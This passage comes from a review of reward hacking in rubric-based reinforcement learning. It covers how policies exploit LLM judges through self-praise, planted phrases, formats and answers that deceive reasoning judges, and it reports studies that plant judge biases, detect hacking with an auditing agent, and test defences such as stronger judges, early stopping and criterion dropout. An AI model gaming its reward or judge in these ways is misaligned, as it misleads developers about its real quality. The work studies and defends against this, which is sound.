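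The team sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36 per cent, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with any judge, although the team did not test this.

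A strong judge did not fully solve the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

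### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this reversal to incomplete rubrics. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that forbid unwanted content or check whether claims are true carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. Rubric writers can more easily list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

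*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the damage to adding up the verdicts, which lets easy points make up for serious failures. The evidence for this explanation is stronger in one respect, because the experiments on aggregation kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the verdicts were converted into a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their own analysis as correlational.

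Those experiments also suggest how much of the loss each explanation accounts for. In medicine, replacing the weighted sum with one overall rating recovered nearly two fifths of the lost appropriateness (the score on physicians' held-out criteria). Adding a criterion about scope recovered about another quarter, although that criterion resembles the held-out ones. About a third of the loss remains unexplained.

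The division isn't clean, because a judge giving an overall rating can mark an answer down for faults that aren't in the rubric, so some of the improvement may come from filling gaps in the rubric. Grouping the original criteria word for word gives the judge less freedom to do this, yet it recovered almost as much of the loss, so most of the improvement probably comes from aggregation. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered less than a third of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may account for more of it there.

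Judge errors probably explain part of the remaining loss. After the medical training, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on nearly half of the physicians' criteria. Before training, it did so on about a quarter of them.

The two explanations describe parts of the same incentive. A score that adds up mostly positive criteria rewards each addition to an answer but doesn't penalize the harm that addition does to the rest of the answer. In medicine, a developer has reason to change both the criteria and the way they are combined.

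### Planting a weakness in the judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't be sure which weakness a policy has found or when it found it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting known biases. Their reward was

r = clean score + 0.5b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge using a rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, planting one feature per run, for eight runs in all.

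The team dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the reward exceeded the clean score by a set margin and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. The policies exploited six of the eight biases. Test scores are for IFBench, an instruction-following test, in the first four rows and HealthBench in the rest. Dashes mark results that the team did not report for the two unhacked runs.

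| Training prompts | Planted feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessings | Never | – | – |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
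| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | Never | – | – |

Training without a planted bias gave 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench, and every hacked policy scored lower. The policies that learned self-praise scored lowest on both tests, below the untrained model's 31.7 and 42.8.

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers rather than bad ones early in training, before any hacking. If 20 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones contain it, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. Within each set of prompts, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, though there were only six runs. Training reinforces a feature with a high ratio along with the good answers that contain it, similar to how natural phrases spread in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Wang and colleagues suspect that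 the policies never exploited the other two biases because the features were too rare in those subjects.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also shows that rarity matters. It predicts which weakness a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces each type of bad answer before training by how often the judge accepts it. In a step with 256 answers, a type that makes up 1 per cent of answers and is accepted 90 per cent of the time earns about 2.3 rewards. A type that makes up 4 per cent and is accepted 60 per cent of the time earns 6.1, so the policy should exploit it first. This product correctly picked the first weakness exploited in all 12 of the main runs with hacking, while the judge's acceptance rate alone picked it in six. The researchers had fine-tuned their small policy to write the bad answers more often, because it hardly ever wrote them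 naturally. All the hacking occurred on hard questions, where a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage.

Whether a model learns to exploit the judge also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed into worthless answers that the judge accepted. A single run without this failure is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

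Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent to find reward hacking in training logs. The agent is given the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from each step, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step when it spread.

The best version found the hacking in all six runs but misdated it by a total of 120 steps. Most of that error came from one run in which the format spread slowly, and the other five dates were each off by at most 16 steps. General coding agents given the same logs also found the hacking in all six runs, but their total errors were 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed it in all three HealthBench runs, perhaps because a stylistic habit looks harmless without earlier answers for comparison.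 The comparison covers only hacked runs with a single planted bias, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Defences during training

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported remedy, but it only reduces the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, and in science the loss fell from 1.65 to 0.31. Stronger judges cost more to run on every rollout, and Liu and colleagues found that a policy can eventually deceive reasoning judges too.

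A developer can afford to use an expensive judge for occasional checks and stop training when that judge's score peaks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but it graded only the test answers every 20 steps. This works only if the check measures what is going wrong. In the medical experiment on aggregation, the rubric score rose while appropriateness fell, so a developer watching only the rubric score would have had no reason to stop. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge's score did not reveal the deception, which the researchers discovered by reading answers.

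Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 test questions, and compute how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

Δ is a per-token average that is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same text without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, and the correlation between the two was at least 0.91. With the weak judges, the training reward gave no indication of when to stop training. But Δ doesn't measure faults that the rubric omits. With the strong judges, Δ kept improving until the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the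 untrained model.

Penalizing a policy for drifting from the original model has worked poorly. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the reference score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight. In the medical experiment, a strong penalty protected the answers mainly by preventing the policy from learning.

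Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric itself a less predictable target. At each step, their method randomly leaves out some criteria, using the same selection for every rollout in a group. If it drops each criterion with probability f, the expected advantage before division by the spread is (1 − f) times its usual value. The random variation around it has variance

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the criterion's weight and δₖ is how far the answer's verdict lies above or below the group's average. If an answer's lead of 1 point comes from one criterion, the variance at f = 0.5 is 0.25. If the lead comes equally from ten criteria, it is 0.025. Shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion therefore get a less consistent reward than broad improvements, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as intuition.

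Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8B policy's average reference score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because a near-duplicate left in place could keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the rollouts differed most lowered the medical score to 27.0.

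Peak scores in medicine were almost the same with and without dropout, between 30.9 and 31.5 per cent. A developer who can find the peak and stop training there does about as well without dropout, so dropout mainly helps those who train past it. The comparison uses one run for each setting.

Developers can also revise the rubric or the judge when they discover a shortcut. According to Yang and colleagues, the AdvancedIF researchers added fixed criteria that penalize known failures, which take extra work to write. Fixing one weakness may achieve little if others remain. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first weakness a policy exploited, the policy exploited another, and the block delayed hacking by only 10 to 20 steps.

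Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers could address several weaknesses at once. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists adversarial retraining among the existing defences for reward models, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for judges. But Liu's team did not retrain a judge while a policy was learning from it, and neither did Mahmoud's, Wang's or Yang's. DeepSeek's policy, which judges its own answers, comes closest, but the company has published no test of whether self-judging prevents hacking.
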